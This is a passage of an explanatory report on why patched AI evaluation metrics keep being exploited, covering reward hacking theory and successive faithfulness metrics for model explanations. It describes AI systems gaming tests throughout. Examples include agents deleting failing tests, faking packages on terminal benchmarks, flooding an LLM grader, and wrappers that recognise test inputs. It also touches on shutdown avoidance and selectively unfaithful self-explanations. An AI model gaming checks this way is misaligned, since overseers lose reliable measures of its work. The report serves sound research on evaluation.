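# Why patched AI evaluation metrics keep being exploited, and whether adversarial testing can stop it

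## What a patch cycle is, and why one might expect it

Developers judge AI systems largely by scores. A coding model gets credit when its program passes a set of tests, a chatbot climbs a leaderboard when another language model prefers its answers, and a safety team counts how often a chatbot gives harmful help. In this report, a *metric* is any procedure that turns a system's behaviour into a score. Benchmarks, language models acting as graders, and the rewards used in training are all metrics.

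A metric stands in for something harder to measure. An *exploit* is a strategy that earns a high score without the quality the metric's designers wanted to measure. For example, a coding agent that deletes the failing tests may get the same full score as one that fixes the bug. *Reward hacking* means using an exploit to raise a reward or score, whether during training or evaluation. When evaluators learn of an exploit, they usually block it with a *patch*, a revision to the metric. Unlike a software patch, this leaves the software being tested unchanged. In a *patch cycle*, someone or something exploits a metric, the designers patch it, and a different exploit then beats the patched version.

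In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). This observation, now called Goodhart's law, predicts that a metric will become a worse measure when someone optimises for it, but not that a repaired metric will fail again.

That second failure needs its own evidence, so a history counts as a patch cycle only if four things are on record: a first metric, an exploit of it, a revision aimed at that exploit, and a second exploit that beats the revision. The revision must be aimed at the exploit because designers also change metrics to make them cheaper or harder, and the failure of such a revision is not evidence about patching. A long list of flaws in a single version does not qualify either.

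### How training finds exploits

People can find exploits by reading the scoring code, but training can also find them without anyone looking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as repeated trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a metric gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Nothing in this process refers to what the designer intended. In the paper's example, a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible may hide things in the wrong cabinets.

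Training rarely reaches the highest possible score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a search that produces a series of candidate behaviours and tends to move towards higher reward. The paper also points to earlier experiments in which reward and real performance rose together for a while, then real performance collapsed as the reward kept climbing. A metric that looked sound early in training can therefore fail later even if nobody has changed it.

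The reward for a language model usually comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second model trained on people's preference judgements to score responses. A verifier is a program, usually a set of tests, that checks whether the system solved the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that both reduce a complicated aim to something much simpler, so that very different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might score the same.

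### A toy example

Suppose honest work on a task scores 70, and three exploits, A, B and C, score 100, 95 and 90. An optimiser picks whatever scores highest.

| Exploits blocked so far | What the optimiser picks | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | exploit A | 100 |
| A | exploit B | 95 |
| A and B | exploit C | 90 |
| A, B and C | honest work | 70 |

Every patch in the table blocks the exploit it was written to block, but after two patches the highest-scoring strategy is still worthless. An evaluator who watches only the top score sees it fall from 100 to 95 to 90, which looks much like a test getting slightly harder.

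Patching can end in two ways. The exploits may run out, which here takes three rounds, or one patch may remove a whole class of them. If A, B and C all work by editing the file that holds the tests, then grading with a copy that the system cannot reach blocks all three, and honest work wins after one round. Exploits that score below honest work's 70 can stay, because they never win. On a harder task where honest work scored only 20, every exploit worth between 20 and 70 would need blocking too. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, gives a general version of this requirement. A metric used as a training reward must have no region of inputs where the score is wrong and that a search can reach.

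The table leaves out several complications. Many verifiers only pass or fail an attempt, so an exploit and an honest solution can both get the maximum score, and that score alone does not determine which one training will favour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training updates favour the hacked response over a correct one with the same reward. A stronger optimiser may also find exploits that a weaker one missed. A patch can also wrongly reject honest solutions, which lowers the 70 and makes the surviving exploits more rewarding by comparison.

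Nobody knows in advance how many exploits a real metric has, but some evidence suggests that it often has more than one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at a computer terminal. The models succeeded on 409 of the tasks, or 22%, in 3,632 separate runs. On one task, fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries each worked independently, so a check that catches the fake packages would not stop the other two.

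### The nearest unblocked strategy

The toy example assumes that B and C exist. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives a reason to expect them. Suppose a search has settled on X as the best option, and the designers add a penalty that covers X. The next-best option is then likely to be some X′ similar enough to X to bring the same payoff but just different enough to escape the penalty.

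The article's example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. Once the system is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, that plan scores well, so the programmers penalise heroin. The best plan is then to give people cocaine, so the programmers penalise every drug on the current list of prohibited substances. The best plan becomes research into a drug that is not on the list. After further patches, the system plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take it voluntarily. All these plans keep the feature that made heroin score well.

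Arbital gives three preconditions for a patch cycle: the system must be running some kind of search, the domain must be so rich that the designers cannot be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of X, and the designers must lack an exact specification of what they want. If either of the last two is absent, patching can end, much as in the toy example. In tic-tac-toe, one can list every square and confirm that no other is strategically almost the same as the centre. Chess is far too large for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its designers do not need endless patches to specify which positions are good.

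Arbital's related article *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant when most simple solutions only recreate the difficulty somewhere else. It gives two causes. Some behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so a system that loses one form of them has reason to adopt another. In other cases, the desired behaviour is complicated but its description is simple, so the behaviour that best fits the description is not the desired one. This second cause bears most directly on metrics. The article adds that patch-resistant problems may still be solvable.

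A critic commenting on the first article argued that sensible people will not build a system of the form "maximise this, but rule out these bad solutions", because it looks so obviously bound to fail. That may be right about advanced AI systems with explicit goals, but it is less reassuring about metrics, since a score plus a list of exclusions is an ordinary design for them.

One possible way out is to treat patches as examples instead of rules. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that, and so on through the colours. If the robot could work out from the first few prohibitions that it should leave all vases alone, a handful of patches would cover the whole class. This looks easy with vases because the class is easy to describe. Arbital is pessimistic about the general case, arguing that a set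 of labelled examples is unlikely to specify every dimension of what people value. Experiments can test whether learned metrics generalise in this way from the exploits in their training data.

An early case with all four elements comes from a war game. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a national tournament of the game Traveller with a fleet he had designed using his program Eurisko. The program altered fleet designs, ran simulated battles between them and drew rules of thumb from the results. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Lenat brought 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, plus a tiny craft that no ordinary enemy could hit. If a battle went badly, he could leave the tiny craft alone at the front, repair everything else behind it and start again. He won easily. Lenat (1983) acknowledged in *EURISKO* that the program had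 found unrealistic loopholes in the rules and very little that would apply to real naval design.

The directors changed the rules to remove the loopholes. They prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Lenat's fleet had also used warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that had to stay behind the line, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The new rules slowed this swap. According to Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics II*, the revisions introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole let a fleet keep its agility by having damaged ships fire on themselves and sink. Lenat won again in 1982, although the directors had published the final rules only about a week beforehand. He told the journalist George Johnson, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), that the directors then said they would discontinue the tournaments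 if he entered and won a third time.

The self-sinking ship fits the argument about neighbours, since both tricks stop a damaged ship from holding back the rest, but the fleet as a whole does so badly. Its core changed from slow and armoured in 1981 to very fast and unarmoured in 1982, which is closer to the opposite of the blocked strategy than to its nearest neighbour. Unlike in the toy example, the patches themselves created exploits.

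Eurisko's share of the credit is open to dispute. Lenat reviewed its output after every 12 hours or so of machine time and removed bad rules. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that even 40% is too high. For the question of patching, it matters little whether the program or Lenat did the searching.

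### A theorem about proxy rewards

Skalse and colleagues study the problem mathematically. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward that stands in for it, and ask whether a change that raises the proxy reward can ever lower the true reward.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that the policy earns on average, and J₂(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

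J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks π above π′, and the true reward ranks π′ above π. Two rewards are *equivalent* on the policy set if they rank all its policies in the same order, and a reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, in any environment, if the policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open, roughly, if one can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, without leaving the set. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, states that are all reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current step.

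A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, with the rewards as weights, so J₁ and J₂ are both linear in those visit counts. Each therefore has a single direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the visit counts raises one value and lowers the other, and a policy set with volume contains policies that differ by such a change.

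In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, the proxy is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more counted room and loses at most the kitchen, so its true value is never lower. This no longer holds if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, for certain, scores 1 on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 and the kitchen for certain scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true measure, so the worse plan has the higher proxy score.

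At first glance, this is discouraging for patching. If a patched proxy is non-trivial and still not equivalent to the true reward, it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets.

For a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 states that every true reward has at least one non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the original statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.) A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the robot's proxy was safe until randomized policies were allowed. Theorem 2 guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so a metric someone has written may still be hackable.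 An infinite set of policies that contains no open set may or may not have a safe proxy. Theorem 1 does not directly cover language models, because a model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, and so the policies it can represent fill no volume in the space of all policies.

The theorem also doesn't cover how likely a search is to find the misordered policies, or how much is lost when it does. One misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Later papers have loosened the definition. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward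 than the policy it started from. Repair can succeed by that standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in the looser sense. The 2022 theorem may therefore explain why some exploit nearly always remains in principle, but not why the next one should be simple or quick to find.

### Selection

Patch cycles may also seem more common than they are because few people write about patches that work. Researchers can publish a new exploit of a revised metric, but usually not a failed attempt to find one. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, documents a successful patch in an appendix. During reinforcement learning, an agent began filling its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model grading them and led it to pass wrong answers. The developers added a general check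 on style. The exploit stopped, and they report that the check prevented further reward hacking.

Exploits also go unrecorded. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly share accounts of them as anecdotes, and 16 of the 26 accounts they collected had not been documented before. The published record is therefore incomplete for both failures and successes, and it doesn't show how often either occurs.

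The audit by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to a rate, because it covered every task in a defined pool, whether or not anyone had complained about it. The models found no exploit in 78% of the tasks, but the share varied widely. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found one in 47 of 89 tasks. The models could not read the verifiers' source code, so the counts of exploitable tasks are better read as minimums. These counts also measure how often a metric is exploitable, not how often a patch fails. Measuring how often patches fail would require choosing a set of patches without regard to what happened after them, then attacking each one.

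## Scores for highlighted-word explanations

Researchers who score explanations have published both their patches and their attacks on those patches, so the whole sequence is easy to follow. The explanations are of a simple kind. A classifier reads a text, such as a film review, and predicts a label, such as "positive". A separate procedure then highlights the words that supposedly mattered most to that prediction. (Explanations that a model writes in its own sentences need different tests.)

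A highlight should be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly identifies the words that caused the model's prediction. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require already knowing which words those were, which is what the highlight is supposed to show. The metrics therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes.

### The ERASER scores

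The best-known scores of this type come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. A highlight that matches those marks looks sensible to a person, but the model may have relied on something else. To measure faithfulness, the benchmark adds two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x. Let r be the highlighted words and x∖r the text without them. Then

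comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence falls a lot when the highlighted words are removed. Low sufficiency is good because it means the model is nearly as confident with only the highlighted words as it is with the full text.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on the full text and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3.

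DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and did not claim they were the best available. They also tested a baseline that highlighted words at random. On film reviews, it scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.187 for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A review with its key words cut out does not look like the reviews the model learned from. If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing information or just the unfamiliar input. Researchers had already raised this worry about similar deletion scores for images, which predate ERASER.

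*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an image classifier's accuracy drops because altered images are unfamiliar to it. The classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar inputs.

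Their patch, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), follows from this experiment. ROAR ranks the pixels in every training and test image by supposed importance and blanks out the top fraction. It then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one does.

Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, putting all 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features. The unpatched score can also go wrong on real images. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that random highlights beat Grad-CAM, a widely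 used method, on a pixel-deletion score without retraining.

ROAR takes a lot of computation, and the retrained model is no longer the one that someone wanted to explain. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that it can only grade large sets of explanations, not individual ones. Their patch scores the same model that is being explained, but changes how that model is trained. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once whole and once with most of its words masked at random, with the same label both times, so masked texts are no longer new to the model when scoring begins. The change lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

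Hase and colleagues also made the original worry more specific. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the scoring procedure replaces the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and other settings, and the score partly measures their effects. They do not guarantee that training on masked texts removes the problem completely.

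### Highlights that give away the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure. Some explanation systems train two networks together: a selector that picks a few words or pixels, and a predictor that predicts the label from those alone. The selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of words or pixels, and the predictor can learn to decode it. One such system, L2X, learned to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still got 96.0% of the digits right. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, but the predictor can use its position if the selector has already recognised the digit and always picks one spot for a 3 and another for a 7.

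This is *label encoding*, in which the choice of what to highlight reveals the answer regardless of the highlighted content. Retraining does not prevent it, because a new model trained on the same masked images can learn the same code. The shape of the mask can also distort scores even when nobody has trained a selector to exploit them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found significant leakage of this kind for popular highlighting methods on real data.

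Jethani and colleagues designed their metric, EVAL-X, to prevent this exploit. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which each pixel or word has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because this random mask carries no information about the label, the evaluator can learn only from the visible pixels or words. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, the evaluator identified 11.4% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing.

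REAL-X, the highlighting method introduced alongside EVAL-X, trains its selector against the same kind of evaluator. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. Hase and colleagues object that a separate evaluator may not reflect the model whose decisions need explaining.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues attacked the original ERASER scores and EVAL-X separately. Against ERASER, they exploited the fact that a masked text, which either lacks the key words or contains only those words, is easy to tell from a normal review. They trained a second network, the case detector, to classify each input as one of these three types and, for a masked text, to identify which label the highlight belonged to.

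They then wrapped the original classifier in a short set of rules:

- On a normal text, return the original model's output.
- On highlighted words alone, return full confidence in the label they belong to.
- On a text without its highlighted words, return zero confidence in that label.

In the film-review example, confidence without the highlighted words drops from 0.4 to 0, and comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7. The highlighted words and the prediction on the real review stay the same. The table gives the results on Movies, ERASER's film-review dataset. Attention here means highlighting the words with the largest attention weights in the network, and integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from blank to the real one.

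| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the wrapped model scored better than every real method on the original model. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average because the original model was already 85.8% confident on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness had much more room to improve, since the original model was still 77.7% confident without those words. The case detector was right 85% to 94% of the time on this dataset, so a better one would have raised the scores further. On two of the other datasets, the wrapped model's performance on ordinary texts dropped by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as masked.

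The attack requires control of the model, so a competitor on a leaderboard could use it, but someone using a highlighting method honestly would not do it by accident. It doesn't affect ROAR or EVAL-X, because both metrics train their own models and don't use the wrapper's invented confidences. Training on masked texts is more vulnerable because it still scores the developer's own model. The developer could put a wrapper around that model too, although Hsia and colleagues did not test this.

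### Getting past EVAL-X

To attack EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues had to manipulate the highlights themselves. They counted how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, they ran the classifier and highlighted the words in the review most typical of the label it predicted. By their definition this is encoding, because the highlights depend on the classifier only through its prediction.

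They counted the trick as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy on the highlighted words fell more than 10% below the system's own accuracy, which was 92.5% throughout. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Tokens highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy | Caught? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.5% | yes |
| 5 | 77.6% | yes |
| 10 | 83.7% | no |
| 20 | 89.4% | no |
| 50 | 91.7% | no |
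| 100 | 92.4% | no |

Ten tokens is still a short highlight, since reviews in this dataset average 774, but the result at that length is close to the threshold. The figures are averages over five evaluators trained from different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points at ten tokens, so some of the evaluators would probably have caught it. By 50 tokens, the result is well away from the threshold.

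A second attack queries the evaluator. Someone who has its weights can search a review for a word that makes it output the desired label, and that word alone passes as an explanation. Hsia and colleagues attacked without the weights by training four imitations of the evaluator on the same public data and combining their votes, which worked at 50 tokens or more. Keeping an evaluator secret therefore gives limited protection if anyone can train a similar one.

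This completes a patch cycle in the sense used here. Explanations can pass ROAR by encoding, EVAL-X was the revision aimed at encoding, and a word count beats EVAL-X. EVAL-X is partly defensible, because "superb" does predict a positive review and the evaluator is right to treat it as evidence. But if a review contains both "superb" and "dreadful", the trick highlights whichever word fits the prediction, and the reader never sees the other. EVAL-X checks only whether the highlighted words support the label and can't check whether the classifier used them.

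### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gave a general definition of encoding, which people had until then recognised mostly from examples. The paper starts with a system that uses a patient's full record to decide between pneumonia and a cold. The system highlights the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither fact is relevant to pneumonia, but anyone who knows how the system works can tell the diagnosis from which one it highlights.

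Write y for the label, v for a set of positions in the input, and x_v for the values at those positions. Let E_v equal 1 if the explanation highlights exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some set of highlights that it produces with positive probability, y and E_v are still dependent once x_v is known. In such cases

q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v = a),

where q is the probability under the data and a stands for the values observed. Knowing that the system chose these words says something about the label that the words themselves do not.

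Puli and colleagues then set two standards for a metric. A *weak detector* never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. A *strong detector* ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that ROAR fails even the weak standard and that EVAL-X meets only the weak one.

A small example from the paper shows why. Three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent coin flips. The label copies x₁ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ when x₃ is 0, each with probability 0.9. The encoding explanation highlights whichever of x₁ or x₂ the label depends on, and never highlights x₃. Once the highlighted feature is removed, the remaining two give no information about the label, so ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score.

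EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true label given the visible values, so numbers closer to zero are better. The formulas give the following scores for this example. The last column is for STRIPE-X, the metric that Puli and colleagues propose instead.

| Highlighted features | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₃ and the feature it points to | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
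| only the feature x₃ points to | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always x₁ | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always x₃ | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The explanation that scores highest under EVAL-X is non-encoding, as the weak standard requires, but it uses two features. If only one feature is allowed, the encoding explanation scores highest. This matters because highlights are usually meant to be short.

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

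STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between y and E_v given x_v, which measures how much the choice of highlight reveals about the label beyond the highlighted values. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. The weight α was 20 in all the experiments. Any explanation that scores below −H(y) encodes, where H(y) is the entropy of the label, about 0.69 when positive and negative labels are equally common.

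STRIPE-X also detected encoding that nobody had planted. In one test, built from pictures of dogs and cats, a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X, a method designed to avoid encoding, on this task and let it highlight only one patch per image. Under this limit, REAL-X highlighted the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image, and STRIPE-X flagged this as encoding.

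In another test, the language model Llama 3 read short reviews in which a second sentence could say to swap the two adjectives in the first. The prompt asked for every word the model had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 highlighted the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69.

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that, for any pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, a large enough α ranks them correctly. The required α grows as the leak gets smaller. With α fixed at 20 and a two-way label, the proof guarantees detection only when the leak, φ, is above about 0.035, so an explanation that leaks less might still score well. The theorem also assumes the true probabilities, which in practice a trained model must estimate. If those estimates are off, a large α can sharply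 lower the score of a non-encoding explanation, while a small α misses some encoding.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on STRIPE-X. That is weak evidence of its strength, because people have little reason to attack a metric unless others compete on it. Deletion scores are still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a highlighting method for images, reports the standard insertion and deletion tests. It also reports ROAD, the test from the 2022 paper on leaking masks, and checks whether the highlights fall on the object in the picture. An exploit would have to pass several different tests, though none has been proven to be a strong detector.

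### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, raise a more general problem. Computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires only the text, the highlight and the model. Whoever produces the highlight has all three, so they can search for the highlight with the best score. Zhou and Shah call a metric that can be optimized this way *solvable*.

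The search builds a ranking of the words one word at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining word in the next place and keeps the 100 best partial rankings. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, it scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random highlights. It took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one ranking at each step scored 0.697 in 0.38 seconds.

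Zhou and Shah found few signs of the problem Goodhart's law would suggest, that these highlights are good at the test and poor at everything else. When words were removed in the order the search ranked them, the model's decision changed after 25.2% were gone, compared with 28.1% for LIME's ranking. Random noise in the rankings hurt the searched explanations somewhat more than the others, but they remained competitive. Zhou and Shah also planted words that a model had to rely on and checked whether each method found them. The search did as well as LIME on single planted words and better on some planted sentences, but slightly worse than another method, SHAP, when the planted words were replacements scattered through the text.

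They accept the difficulty. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really capture what people want from an explanation, then the highlight that maximises them is by definition the explanation, and a search that finds it would not be exploiting the scores.

This works better against search than against the wrapper. The search looks for the model's best highlight without changing the model, whereas the wrapper changes the model so that almost any highlight scores well. On real reviews, random words matter no more to the wrapped model than they did before. Its confidence does collapse when they are removed, which could be taken as evidence that they are important, but this happens only on altered texts that no user would submit.

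Once the metric becomes the definition, a high score is also no longer evidence that the definition is good. Zhou and Shah point out that any method can be made to win by scoring explanations on how closely they match its output. They would rather test whether an explanation helps people do a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation in a model, and they cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations help. The test with planted words is not solvable in their sense, because the highlighting method has no access to the list of planted words. However, the test can only cover the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant.

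## Scores for explanations that models write themselves

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers score these explanations by changing the question and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. They cannot score them by deleting highlighted words, because the explanations often contain words that are not in the question.

### The Counterfactual Test

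*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test (CT). The tester inserts a word into the question and asks the model again. If the answer changes, the word presumably mattered, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

In one of their examples, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument. It had to decide whether the statement "A tall person in a suit" followed from this, contradicted it, or did neither. The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person." Adding the word "blue" had changed the answer, but the explanation did not mention it.

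Atanasova and colleagues tested several versions of T5, a small language model, on three datasets. They found at least one such unmentioned word for 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. They warned that the CT is an incomplete measure of faithfulness, because it covers only the reasons for changed answers and its results depend on how well the tester searches for influential words. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text, though they expected this to be rare.

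### Repeating the question

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out a trivial exploit. An explanation that repeats the whole question always includes the inserted word, so it gets a perfect CT score whatever the model's reasons were.

A milder form of this had already distorted results without anyone trying to cheat. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out 24.1% of the inserted words that had changed its answer. On e-SNLI, which contains sentence pairs like the one about the suit, they left out 29.3%. The ECQA explanations therefore scored as more faithful on the CT. But they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer, probably because the explanations were long and often repeated large parts of the question.

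The patch was the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. It first measures how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

shift = ½ · Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. In one example, adding "joyous" to a sentence about horses produced a shift of 0.7. The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. The CCT reverses the ranking of the two datasets, with Llama 2 70B scoring 0.411 on e-SNLI and 0.083 on ECQA.

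Measuring the size of the shift also fixes a second fault. The CT counts a word as influential if it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves the probability from 1% to 49%.

The ranking can reverse. For example, suppose a tester inserts 100 words, and 10 of them change the prediction. Model A mentions a random 90% of the inserted words, while model B is more selective.

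| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influential words mentioned | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Other words mentioned | 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| CT score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correlation of mention with impact | 0 | 0.49 |

For simplicity, the last row counts each word as either changing the prediction or not. Model B mentions 16 words and leaves out 84, so its correlation is

(7 · 81 − 3 · 9) / √(10 · 90 · 16 · 84) ≈ 0.49.

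For model A the numerator is 9 · 9 − 1 · 81, which is zero. If its explanation mentions a word, a reader learns nothing about whether that word mattered.

### What the proof covers

The 2024 paper described the CCT as a metric that "cannot be trivially gamed". *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gave this phrase an exact meaning. A metric is *α-gameable* on a dataset if, with unlimited data, some model can reach an expected score of at least α even though whether its explanations mention a word is statistically independent of whether that word affects its predictions.

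Their first theorem states that the CT is 1-gameable on every dataset. The proof uses a model that picks answers at random and repeats the entire question as its explanation. This explanation includes every influential word, so it scores 1, the maximum.

The second theorem states that the CCT is at most 0-gameable. If mention and impact are independent, their covariance is zero, and the measured correlation approaches zero as the data grow. (When an explanation mentions every word, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers treat as no correlation.) The theorem covers repeating the question, staying silent, mentioning words at random, and any other strategy that ignores which words mattered, so a tester does not have to think of them one by one.

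A positive score therefore requires some information about which words mattered, but the theorem does not specify the source of that information. On common-sense questions, the words that influence a competent model are often the ones a person would expect. Siegel and colleagues note that a model trained to write plausible explanations may mention those words without accurately describing how it reached its answer. The word count got past EVAL-X because of a similar gap.

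The tests also insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so a model could mention only the influential adjectives and adverbs and still score well. The scoring program just checks whether the inserted word appears in the text, so it would accept a bare list of words, or even "the word *blue* is irrelevant". The most worrying possibility that Siegel and colleagues raise is a model that explains itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its reasons. A test built from harmless questions would probably miss this.

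### Rare words and long explanations

The 2025 paper also found that two things other than faithfulness affect the CCT. One is how rarely an inserted word changes the answer. If model B keeps mentioning 70% of influential words and 10% of the others, its correlation falls from 0.61 when half the inserted words are influential to 0.49 when one in ten is and 0.19 when one in a hundred is. Influential words can be nearly this rare in practice. On ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B.

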